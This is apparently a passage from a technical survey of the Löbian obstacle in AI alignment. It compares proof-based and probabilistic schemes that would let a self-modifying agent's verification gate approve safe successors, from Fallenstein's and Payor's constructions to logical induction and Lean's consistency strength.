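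The drawback is that every Dₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem as before, with σ now standing for "every Dₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent". Suppose PA proves σ. Then Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent, and the argument inside Dₙ has two cases. If n encodes a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent. If n doesn't, the axioms of Dₙ imply that the theorem of Dₙ₊₁ is true, so ZF is again inconsistent. Every Dₙ therefore proves ZF inconsistent, which is σ, and by Löb's theorem σ holds without the supposition.

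For a gate, the harm depends on the kind of claim it has to prove. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in ZF and opens a relief valve when it finds one. D₀ proves that the valve will open, but it never will. Claims that something never happens are safer, because any that D₀ proves are true. Suppose D₀ proved that the pressure never exceeds the limit, and this were false. A finite calculation would show the breach, PA would confirm the calculation, and D₀ would be inconsistent, which it is not. A designer could therefore use these theories for prohibitions, as long as nobody relied on them to prove that something will eventually happen.

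Lean needs a different condition in the axioms. Its logic is strong enough to prove ZF consistent, so adding axioms that prove it inconsistent would produce a contradiction. The condition would have to mention a theory too strong for Lean to prove consistent.

### One theory that parent and child can share

Parent and child use different theories in both of these schemes. Fallenstein wanted all generations to use a single theory, and proposed a method called parametric polymorphism. The name comes from programming languages, where it describes code that can work on many types of data.

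Add to T a symbol κ that stands for some natural number, without saying which, and call the result Tκ. For each statement φ, which may mention κ, there is an extra axiom:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

For example, if Tκ proves that a machine will run safely for κ days, this axiom implies that it will run safely for κ − 1 days, provided κ isn't zero. Unlike the axioms on the ladder, these are about proofs in the theory that contains them.

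*How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, Fallenstein's follow-up post, shows by induction that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially because their condition, κ > 0, is false. Suppose that everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true by the supposition. Since n is now κ − 1, this means φ(κ − 1) is true, as the axioms require. The axioms therefore hold for n + 1, and so does everything that follows from them.

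With the absurdity ⊥ in place of φ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". Tκ can't prove that κ > 0, because all its theorems also have to hold when κ is 0, so it can't use the axiom to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. For the same reason, any theorem of Tκ that doesn't mention κ, such as one about ordinary numbers or programs, is already a theorem of T.

An agent uses κ to count generations. Let Safe(X, n) mean that in every chain of at most n programs starting with X, in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate. Safe(X, 0) is trivially true and Safe(X, 1) means only that X takes the chocolate. The agent, called Botκ here, follows this rule:

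take the chocolate, and accept Y exactly when Tκ proves Safe(Y, κ).

When Botκ receives its own code, Tκ proves Safe(Botκ, κ) as follows. If κ is 0, the statement is trivial. If κ > 0, let Y be any program that Botκ accepts. The code of Botκ implies that Tκ proves Safe(Y, κ), and the extra axiom then gives Safe(Y, κ − 1). So Botκ takes the chocolate, and every successor it accepts is safe for the next κ − 1 programs, which makes Botκ safe for κ programs. Because Tκ proves this, Botκ accepts its copy.

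The argument doesn't depend on how long Botκ searches for proofs, so it also covers a successor that searches for longer. In the original post, the parent examines the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems of its theory and the child examines the first 4↑↑↑↑4 (the arrows denote numbers far too large to write out), and the parent still accepts the child. The designers can also conclude more than Tκ can prove. They know that the theorem Safe(Y, κ) is true for every value of κ, so they can conclude Good(Y), which means that Y is safe in chains of any length.

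This construction has the fewest errors and gaps of any in this section, but it took some time to get right. Fallenstein's first proof used the expression K − 1 (the posts write K for κ) where the definition allowed only a particular number. Fallenstein found the mistake while answering a reader's question in the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The version in the follow-up had another gap, because its axioms covered one complete statement at a time, while the agent has to reason about every program Y at once. Letting φ contain a variable for Y closes the gap, and the induction works as before. Fallenstein later reported a repaired proof. According to a document from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, a related version called model polymorphism passed peer review, and Fallenstein and Soares presented it at a conference in 2014. A later section describes its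 implementation in the proof assistant HOL4.

Fallenstein also had a doubt about the method that would remain even if the proof were corrected. The method fits a puzzle that proceeds in rounds, where "safe for κ − 1 more rounds" is an obvious weakening of "safe for κ rounds". Fallenstein was unsure whether it would carry over to a system that weighs costs and benefits over an open-ended future, because such a system's goals aren't divided into rounds. The method does suit the pump's pressure limit, which applies to each version in turn.

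To use parametric polymorphism with Lean, designers would declare κ as an unspecified natural number and let the gate accept any axiom of the required form. The gate would need a small program to check that the coded statement in each axiom matched the statement written beside it. Its users would have to trust that program as well as the kernel.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's proposal, in *Working through a small tiling result*, leaves T unchanged and relaxes the definition of a good program. Call the new property Good\*:

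Good\*(X) means that X takes the chocolate and, for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □Good\*(Y).

The old definition required the successors of X to be good, while the new one requires only that this be provable in T. Good\* appears in its own definition, but only inside □, so it can be constructed by the same method as the self-referring sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. One reader of the post objected that many properties might fit the definition, and that agents built with different ones would reject each other. The reader then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all such properties provably equivalent.

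Let Bot\* take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when T proves Good\*(Y). Replacing "Bot\* accepts Y" by □Good\*(Y) in the definition gives

T ⊢ Good\*(Bot\*) ↔ for every Y, (□Good\*(Y) → □Good\*(Y)).

The right-hand side is the claim that each statement implies itself. T proves this immediately, so Bot\* accepts its copy. The same step for Bot led to □Good(Y) → Good(Y), which T can't prove.

The proof is only a few lines long, so a limit on proof length is not a problem. A real gate also doesn't need an oracle. It only has to satisfy "if the gate installs Y, then T contains a proof of Good\*(Y)", which it does if it checks a complete proof before installing anything.

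Payor says the idea isn't new and credits it to Giles, a forum member who proposed it 13 years earlier. A commenter from that time, writing under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, set out the idea by calling a program "quasi-safe" if it doesn't fail at step 0, PA proves that it doesn't fail at step 1, PA proves that PA proves that it doesn't fail at step 2, and so on. The commenter expected that a stronger theory than PA could show that quasi-safe programs never fail.

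Suppose Bot\* accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. From Good\*(Bot\*), T can conclude that Good\*(Y) has a proof, but not that Y takes the chocolate. For Z, T can conclude only that there is a proof that Good\*(Z) has a proof. Someone who assumes from outside T that T is sound can infer that each proved statement is true, and so show, one program at a time, that every program in the chain takes the chocolate. Good\*(X) therefore implies Good(X) if T is sound, but T can't prove its own soundness.

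This construction can fail if T is unsound, even if T is consistent. Let T be PA with the added axiom that PA proves 0 = 1, as in the earlier example. T proves that T proves everything, so □Good\*(Z) is a theorem of T for every program Z. Let Y be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts any successor. T proves Good\*(Y), because T proves that every successor Y accepts is provably good. Bot\* therefore accepts Y, Y accepts the program R, which refuses the chocolate, and the chain fails at its third member.

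The original Bot would have refused Y, even with the same false axiom. Y accepts R and R turns down the chocolate, so PA can refute Good(Y) by following the two programs' code, and a consistent theory can't prove what it also refutes. Payor's change therefore lets the gate approve its own kind but requires more trust in T. Consistency was enough to make Bot reject such successors, but for Bot\* to do so, T must also be right whenever it proves that some proof exists. Because the self-approval works for any T, Bot\*'s acceptance of its own copy is no evidence that its theory is sound.

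#### Approving no more than the parent would

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* contains a rule that looks different from Payor's. Another forum writer, Wei Dai, had suggested it by email in 2017. Under this rule, X takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. X obviously accepts only programs that X would accept, so it accepts its own copy.

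The two rules are the same. Bot\* accepts Z exactly when □Good\*(Z), so Good\*(Y) means that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that Bot\* would accept. This is Wei Dai's condition, so by the uniqueness that answered the reader's objection, the two programs accept exactly the same successors.

Seen in this way, the rule would let through a faster kernel for the same logic if T could prove that every proof the new kernel accepts is a genuine proof in that logic. This is a claim about a program's correctness, which T can establish without proving its own soundness. A gate with extra axioms would normally fail, since it might approve programs that the current gate would refuse. In comments on the 2012 post, Fallenstein objected that a similar scheme was limiting because it required that a better successor never do anything its parent wouldn't.

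Payor gives an example of a successor that Bot\* wrongly rejects. Let W take the chocolate and accept Y when T proves that a proof of Good\*(Y) exists. If T is sound, such a proof does exist whenever T proves that it does, so W is as safe as Bot\*. But to accept W, Bot\* would need T to prove

for every Y, (□□Good\*(Y) → □Good\*(Y)).

For the chocolate-refusing program R, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. If T proved that, Löb's theorem would give a proof of □⊥, so T would prove its own inconsistency, which no sound theory does.

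A gate like W could plausibly arise in practice. Proofs about large programs can be enormous, so engineers might prefer a gate that accepted a short certificate together with a general theorem that every valid certificate corresponds to some full proof. If checking the certificate proved in T only that a full proof existed, the new gate would be a version of W, and Bot\* would reject it. Expanding each certificate into the full proof avoids the problem but gives up the benefit of short certificates. Payor considers allowing any number of nested □ symbols but expects that to cause other difficulties. He calls the construction brittle because it works by adding a □ immediately before a proof search.

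In the comments on the 2012 post, Yudkowsky raised a different objection to schemes in which an agent recognises its own code. Every such scheme he and Herreshoff had considered treated "modify myself" differently from "do something in the world". An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors would get no benefit from the special rule for self-modification, although the copy would behave like any other successor. The objection also matters for Bot\* if it can act outside its gate, because the self-approval theorem covers only what the gate accepts. Engineers would have to close off other ways of starting new code, just as they would with a fixed gate.

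The exact wording of a rule that compares successors with the parent matters a great deal. cousin_it also considers a program X that accepts Y when T proves "if X is good, then Y is good". It seems cautious, but it accepts every program. By definition, if X is good and X accepts Y, then Y is good. So T proves that if X accepts Y, then "if X is good, then Y is good" is true. But X accepts Y exactly when T proves that same conditional statement, so T proves

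□(Good(X) → Good(Y)) → (Good(X) → Good(Y)).

By Löb's theorem, T proves the part in the last brackets, so X accepts every Y. cousin_it's own fix is to accept Y when T proves that Y can't fail in fewer steps than X. Failing in two steps, for example, means accepting a program that turns down the chocolate. This rule also accepts its own copy, and cousin_it found a program that this rule accepts but Wei Dai's rejects.

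Of the schemes so far, Payor's would require the least change to a Lean gate. It needs only a definition of a Lean proof, a definition of Good\*, and a proof for each successor that its gate installs nothing without a Lean proof of Good\*. It needs no new axioms.

### Logics that drop one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem requires that □ meet three conditions and that self-referring sentences exist. A logic that fails any of these requirements might let an agent trust itself outright. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* explores this for logics of knowledge and belief, in which □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". For knowledge, the third condition is that an agent who knows something also knows that she knows it, which philosophers call positive introspection.

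Ahrenbach, who wrote the paper, argues that people can reason about self-referring sentences, so a logic for human-like agents must include them. He then shows that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory when they include such sentences. His own two logics drop positive introspection but keep the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true and that her beliefs are consistent. In one logic, she believes φ only if it seems possible to her that she knows φ, and in the other, only if her evidence leaves it possible that she knows φ.

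Dropping positive introspection blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but it doesn't make the part of these logics that deals with knowledge safe from paradox. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L".

1. If the agent knows L, then L is true, since whatever she knows is true. But L says that she doesn't know L. So she doesn't know L.
2. That is exactly what L says, so the logic proves L.
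3. Both logics have a rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. So she knows L, which contradicts the first step.

Logicians call this the knower paradox, and the argument doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's proof that his logics are sound doesn't rule out the contradiction, because it covers only their listed axioms, which don't include a sentence like L. The argument doesn't apply to the belief half, because beliefs don't have to be true. But for the same reason, "the successor believes this action is safe" doesn't imply that the action is safe, and a parent needs that implication.

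For a proof checker, the third condition follows from arithmetic rather than from an assumption about psychology. T proves □φ → □□φ because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can confirm any finite calculation. A designer would need a much weaker theory of arithmetic to avoid the condition.

Some weak theories can prove their own consistency. Willard's *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* studies arithmetics based on subtraction and division. Those that don't prove that any two numbers have a product can prove the consistency of certain restricted kinds of proof. Those that also don't prove that any two numbers have a sum can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs. Even these are too weak to prove their standard reflection principle, so a parent using one still couldn't infer from a child's proof that the conclusion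 was true. Lean's logic proves that sums and products always exist, and its users could hardly verify software without those facts.

### The constructions compared

In the table, a design also counts as tiling if each generation uses the next theory on a list.

| Construction | What its designers have to trust | Does it tile without limit? | Are its theorems true of the ordinary numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
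| Ladder T, T+1, T+2 | The soundness of T, which makes every higher level sound | No. A line starting at T+n has at most n further generations that use the ladder | Yes, if T is sound |
| Herreshoff's descending theories | The consistency of ZF, and that nobody relies on proofs that something will eventually happen | Yes | No. Every theory on the list proves that ZF is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism | The soundness of T, and a goal that divides into steps | Yes | Yes, for every value of κ, if T is sound |
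| Payor's Good\* (the same rule as Wei Dai's) | The soundness of T, especially when T proves that some proof exists | Yes, but it rejects some safe successors, such as W | Yes, if T is sound, but the self-approval theorem doesn't state that successors are safe |
| Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics | That whatever the agent knows is true | Not shown, since they include no rule for approving successors | They aren't theories of numbers, and self-reference makes their knowledge axioms contradictory |

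## Replacing a proof of soundness with high probability

Mathematicians trust Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without a proof that it is sound. They have used it for about a century, nobody has found a contradiction in it, and they can explain why its axioms seem true. A learned system could presumably come to trust Lean's logic in the same way. It could then be 99.9% sure that its checker is sound, so it would not need a proof.

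Löb's theorem limits what T proves, so it doesn't forbid replacing a proof of T's soundness with a high probability that T is sound. Bot, the chocolate program, accepts Y exactly when T proves Good(Y). Bot is therefore good exactly when every statement Good(Y) that T proves is true, and T proves this equivalence. So a parent that is 99.9% sure of T's soundness should be at least 99.9% sure that Bot is good, and it can install Bot if its own rule requires no more than that.

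The parent now accepts soundness as a premise based on evidence, as the pump operator's engineers did. The premise could be false. How much that matters over a long line of successors depends on whether the risk recurs with each approval.

### One shared risk or a thousand separate ones

If each approval independently has a 0.1% chance of letting in a bad successor, the chance that 1,000 approvals are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If instead the only risk is a single 0.1% chance that T is unsound, the chance that every approval is correct is at least 99.9%, however many there are.

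| Number of approvals | All correct, with a separate 0.1% risk each time | All correct, with one shared 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | at least 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | at least 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | at least 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | at least 99.9% |

If a designer knows only that each of 1,000 approvals has a 0.1% risk of failure, and not how the risks are related, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

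The shared risk looks much better for a single chain, but the table doesn't show that an operator running 1,000 separate systems on the same unsound logic could lose all of them to the same flaw. External checkers can't catch that flaw, but they reduce separate errors. If a second checker misses only one in 1,000 of the errors the first lets through, the risk per approval falls to one in a million, and 1,000 approvals carry a total risk of about 0.1%.

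A bug in the kernel doesn't fit neatly into either column, because every approval shares it but it does harm only when a submitted proof triggers it. A learned prover that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something may find the bug much sooner than ordinary users would, and can then use it again. A low error rate on proofs written by people is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on that prover's proofs.

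So far the successor has been Bot, which acts only on proofs. The parent, however, acted on a probability, and a successor that reasons as the parent does would do the same. Call this program ProbBot:

take the chocolate, and accept Y when the probability of Good(Y) is at least 99.9%.

To accept its own copy, ProbBot has to be 99.9% sure that every program it would ever accept is good. Trusting T is no longer enough for this, because ProbBot can accept programs for which T has no proof. Suppose its judgments are well calibrated, and one in 1,000 of the programs it accepts is bad. With enough possible successors, the programs it would accept almost certainly include a bad one. ProbBot should then refuse its own copy, for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem.

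A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggested shrinking the permitted risk with each generation, so that the whole chain is still very likely to succeed. For example, the nth approval could be allowed a risk of 0.1% divided by n(n + 1). These risks never add up to more than 0.1%, even over an endless chain. But the tenth approval would be allowed a risk of only about one in 110,000, and the thousandth about one in a billion. Each approval would therefore need stronger evidence than the last, while the successors probably became harder to judge.

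### A language that contains its own probabilities

A system that evaluates its own judgments needs a way to describe them. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that an expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, since it could then state the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a loophole. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation.) A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a function P that gives its own probability for each sentence. P obeys a reflection principle:

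if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".

A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5" to show why P needs values between 0 and 1. If P(G) were 0, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 0.5". That statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 1, similar reasoning would make it 0. The only stable value is 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any other margin around 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

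This small imprecision is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. Here □φ means "φ has probability at least 99%". P assigns probability 0 to 0 = 1, so by the reflection principle it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability is below 99%. It therefore also assigns probability 1 to "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 99%, then 0 = 1", while still assigning probability 0 to 0 = 1. The ten-line proof given earlier fails at line 5, □L → □□L. If L has probability exactly 99%, the reflection principle ensures that P assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability is above 98.9%, or above 98.99%, but not to the statement that it is at least 99%.

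Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles, and neither does the 2013 result about P. That result's proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable P exists without giving a way to compute it. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the Löbian obstacle would count as resolved only after someone supplied a computable version and worked through a self-modifying agent that used it.

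### Learning to trust a theory, and a later self

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplied an algorithm that can run, at least in principle. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day as a slow theorem prover produces proofs. The paper treats each probability as a market price. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit, meaning that no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

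A logical inductor's confidence in T grows much as a mathematician's does. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that T has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for any other consistent theory, including theories stronger than T, so the method could also cover a successor with stronger axioms. A program that assumed consistency until it found a contradiction would match both results, but a logical inductor also learns to assign low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories, often long before anyone could write out the contradiction.

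If T is sound, it can neither prove nor refute the unrestricted statement "T is consistent", and a logical inductor's probability for any such statement settles strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this probability needn't be high. It could settle at 60%, for example. Since Good(Bot) implies that T is consistent, the inductor's probability for Good(Bot) would then settle at 60% or less. The inductor has high confidence in proofs up to any length a designer can specify, but the theorems don't guarantee the 99.9% confidence in T as a whole that the original objection assumed.

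The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own later beliefs. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p,

with an error that disappears as the days go by. If the inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 99.9%, it should now give φ a probability of about 99.9% or more. This is the nearest probabilistic counterpart to □φ → φ, the statement that T can't prove about its own proofs. It also doesn't require the inductor to know how its later self will reach its conclusions.

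The inductor's trust in its future probabilities has to be approximate. Let φ be the sentence "the inductor's later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability were 50% or more, φ would be false, so an inductor that could see the exact figure would be wrong to defer to it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes how to avoid this by giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its future probabilities.

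A gate needs decisions as well as beliefs, and a logical inductor doesn't make any. Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling result for an agent that uses one to choose between two actions on each turn. As time passes, the agent stops expecting to gain by handing its next few choices to another program. The result assumes that the agent's estimates remain sensible after a short run of choices it didn't make, and an accompanying analysis of the proof found several obstacles to extending it:

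- The other program has to pick its actions without looking at the agent's own probabilities, so the agent can work out those actions in advance. A successor as capable as the agent wouldn't meet this condition.
- The number of choices handed over has to stay fixed. Each further step needs another approximate equality to hold, and if the proof has to cover more steps every day, there may never be a day on which all of them hold closely enough.
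- An agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code is usually such an action.
- A later self that has forgotten something may be a worse guide than the present one.
- Some environments could predict the agent's choice and punish it, giving the agent a reason to become something else.

The second obstacle, as in the arithmetic above, is that errors can add up as the number of steps grows, even if the error at each step tends to zero.

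### An agent with no reason to modify itself

Demski and colleagues say their paper turns from agents that must prove their actions acceptable to agents that maximize expected utility, for which Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. A reply in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post recruiting people for this research, argues against trying to prove a safety condition for every action. The writer would rather prove safety properties of the whole system, then check what happens when the assumptions are only approximately true.

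The paper's main theorem is that, under five assumptions, an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) never strictly prefers to modify itself. For each observation it might make, a UDT agent picks the response that is best according to the beliefs it had before observing anything.

The paper's example is a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron. Suppose the rewiring would force the robot to respond in a certain way to some other observation. The first assumption is that rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder while already being disposed to respond that way. The second is that each modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications. Rewiring then can't be worth more than the best pair of responses the robot could give without it. The remaining assumptions imply that the robot expects to do that well anyway. It knows that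 it follows UDT, it expects its separate choices to fit together, and it has what the authors call Faith in Joint Argmax. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)

Faith in Joint Argmax requires the robot to value "I will make my part of the best pair of choices" at least as highly as it would if it knew which choice that was. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They regard this requirement as almost a violation of the Vingean principle, under which a parent should reason about its child's actions only in general terms. They call their results mathematical sketches and note that the agent has to reason about its own expectations, which a full treatment would need to handle with something like the 2013 function P.

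Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem only rules out a motive for self-modification. It doesn't establish which modifications a gate should accept. The agent may also be indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is. And the proof works for any utility function, so the result would preserve a harmful goal as well as a good one.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up that cites the paper as "DHR25", tries to weaken the chess assumption. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice and argues that the average error falls to zero as the agent learns. This is progress if the argument is correct, but the average can fall to zero while serious errors continue. An agent that made a serious error on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would make 10 in its first 1,000 rounds and only 20 in its first million, and a single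 bad self-modification could be permanent. Demski and colleagues also mention that an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Grounds for trusting the probabilities

Payor, who proposed the Good\* rule, asks in the comments on his post why anyone should trust a probability distribution on the safety questions that matter. The best answer he knows of is logical induction, but he doesn't find it sufficient. Its guarantees apply in the limit, so a logical inductor would still meet the definition if someone changed its beliefs arbitrarily on any finite number of days. Its eventual recovery doesn't help if it approves a successor on one of those days. Payor also suspects that whatever works with probabilities could be made to work in logic, once someone finds what is missing.

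His question is harder to answer for a system that is trained rather than designed. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems apply to an algorithm that they call impractical, and nobody has shown that a trained neural network meets their criterion. When a language model reports 99.9% confidence that a successor is safe, no theorem relates that number to whether the successor is safe. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover such a model either, because it assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and changes one response at a time, whereas a single training step can change a network's responses to almost every input.

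Testing can give designers some reason to trust a model. If the model judged 3,000 independent test successors without a mistake, they could be about 95% confident that its error rate on successors of that kind was below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million tests. The designers would also have to know the right answer to every test, so they would mostly test the model on successors that people can already judge.

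## How strong Lean's logic is and what it can prove about itself

Someone outside a Lean-based gate has to assume that Lean's logic is sound. Logicians have measured how strong that assumption is by comparing Lean's logic with set theory. Their results also show how much of its own logic Lean can prove consistent, and therefore which successors a parent using Lean could approve.

### Universes and inaccessible cardinals

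The comparison uses ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, together with axioms about inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking the power set of a smaller set or the union of a smaller number of smaller sets. If such a cardinal exists, the sets below it satisfy every axiom of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. As *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains, ZFC therefore can't prove that one exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

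Let ZFC(n) be ZFC plus the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Each extra cardinal makes the theory much stronger. For example, ZFC(1) proves that ZFC is consistent, that ZFC plus the statement "ZFC is consistent" is consistent, and so on for any number of repetitions.

Lean has an endless sequence of universes. The lowest, Prop, contains statements. Type 0 contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers, Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on. Function types and inductive types built from members of one universe stay in that universe, much as sets built by the usual operations from sets below an inaccessible cardinal stay below it.

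In *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997), Werner turned this resemblance into a pair of translations between set theory and the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, the type theory behind Rocq and Lean. In one direction, types become sets, and each extra universe needs another inaccessible cardinal. In the other direction, a set becomes a tree with one branch for each of its members. The empty set is a node with no branches, and the set containing only the empty set is a node with one branch, which leads to a node with no branches. Two trees represent the same set if every branch of each matches some branch of the other. If the labels on the branches come from types in Type 0, the type of all such trees is in Type 1. With a form of the axiom of choice, these trees satisfy ZFC, and each further universe adds one inaccessible cardinal.

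Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis proves that Lean, with its three standard axioms, including choice, is consistent if ZFC(n) is consistent for every n. Carneiro later found an error in the thesis's proof that each Lean expression has essentially one type, but the consistency result can be proved without that step. The thesis was about Lean 3, and its proof doesn't directly cover new features of Lean 4's kernel, such as nested inductive types. A 2023 dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich deals with some of them.

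A designer who removed the axiom of choice from the gate to assume less would still be trusting a logic that ZF can't prove consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves ZF consistent in Lean's logic without choice, assuming only that every statement is true or false. Choice had looked essential to Lean's strength because of Replacement, the ZF axiom by which, if each member of a set determines exactly one object, those objects also form a set. Building the tree for the new set requires a function that produces the objects, and in Lean a proof that each object exists doesn't by itself supply one. Carneiro uses Lean's recursion over well-founded relations to show that either the trees satisfy Replacement or some level of the set hierarchy is already a model of ZF, and in both cases ZF is consistent. The proof is about 2,000 lines of Lean 4 and uses only Prop, Type 0 and Type 1.

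### Which theorems the two theories share

Two theories can each be consistent if the other is and still prove different things about programs. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC and ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". As with PA and the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1, the second theory is consistent if ZFC is. But it proves that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will succeed, and nobody should believe that proof. So the results of Werner and Carneiro gave a reason to think Lean consistent but left open whether its theorems deserved the same trust as those of set theory.

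Bresolin and Mamino closed this gap for second-order arithmetic, the language that can talk about all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers. Let ZFC(∞) be ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. For every sentence φ of second-order arithmetic,

Lean proves φ exactly when ZFC(∞) proves φ.

The language can express nearly any claim about software. A number can encode a program, an input or a finite run, and a set of numbers can encode an endless series of sensor readings. The theorem also concerns φ as people would ordinarily write it in each system, using Lean's own type of natural numbers in one and the usual set of natural numbers in the other.

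A proof of φ in ZFC(∞) can be carried over to Lean. The proof has finitely many steps, so ZFC(n) proves φ for some n. Lean can build Werner's trees for ZFC(n), and φ is true of the numbers among those trees. Bresolin and Mamino match each of these numbers with one of Lean's natural numbers, and each set of them with a set of Lean's numbers. Working up from the simplest parts of φ, they show that φ holds for the numbers among the trees exactly when it holds for Lean's numbers. They formalised this matching in Lean 4.

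The matching matters because Lean can also build a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" is true. Such a model contains "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and one of them counts in the model as the code of a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. A theorem about that model's numbers might be false of Lean's numbers.

The other direction starts with a Lean proof of φ, which uses only finitely many universes. Carneiro's model interprets Prop as a set with two members, for false and true, and each higher universe as the collection of sets below some inaccessible cardinal. φ is true in this model, and Lean's numbers correspond to the ordinary numbers of set theory. So ZFC(n) proves φ for a large enough n, though this half of the argument has been proved only on paper and not checked by a computer.

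"Infinitely many" has to mean a separate axiom for each n: there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, there are at least two, and so on. *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute, 2025), a forum discussion that anticipated the theorem informally, states the theory this way. A single axiom that infinitely many exist is strictly stronger, as *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022) shows by comparing it with a weaker axiom that already gives every finite case. The theorem would be false for the stronger version, which proves that every ZFC(n) is consistent and therefore that Lean is consistent. Lean's consistency is a statement about numbers, so if the theorem held, Lean would prove it too, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

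The equivalence is a reason to trust one theory only if you already trust the other. Someone who accepts what ZFC(n) proves about numbers for every n should accept what Lean proves about them. Someone who thinks only that these theories are consistent has weaker grounds for trusting Lean's proofs, though they are enough for some safety claims.

The result also suggests a way to check Lean proofs in a different logic, which current external checkers don't do because they all use Lean's. Bresolin and Mamino point out that software could translate Lean proofs about numbers into proofs for Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory. Somebody would first have to formalise Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, which they describe as a substantial job.

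### When consistency is enough

Suppose a consistent theory T can carry out calculations, as PA and Lean's logic can. If T proves that every item on an endless list passes a mechanical check, then every item does pass, because T could verify any counterexample and would then contradict itself. For example, if T proves that a program doesn't open a certain valve at any step of its run, then the program never opens it. Herreshoff's descending theories were reliable about claims of this kind, even though they prove that ZF is inconsistent.

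A claim that something will eventually happen needs more than consistency, as the relief valve example showed. Suppose a successor that receives a stop request searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops only after finding one. ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" proves that the successor stops, but if ZFC is consistent, the successor keeps running.

To trust a proof that the successor stops, the designers need T to be right whenever it proves that a particular program halts. Logicians call this property Σ₁-soundness, and Payor's rule Good\* depends on it. Σ₁-soundness also covers the more useful claim that the successor stops in every situation where someone asks it to. If T proves this general claim, it also proves, for each such situation, that one particular run halts.

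Designers can often avoid the stronger requirement by adding a deadline, because consistency is then enough. "The successor stops within 1,000 steps of any request" means that it is not running at step 1,001 in any situation, and a calculation can check each situation. An operator would also want a deadline in practice, since a machine proved to stop eventually could still take a million years.

| Safety claim | What makes it true, if T proves it |
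|---|---|
| The pressure never exceeds the limit | T is consistent |
| The software stops within 1,000 steps of any request | T is consistent |
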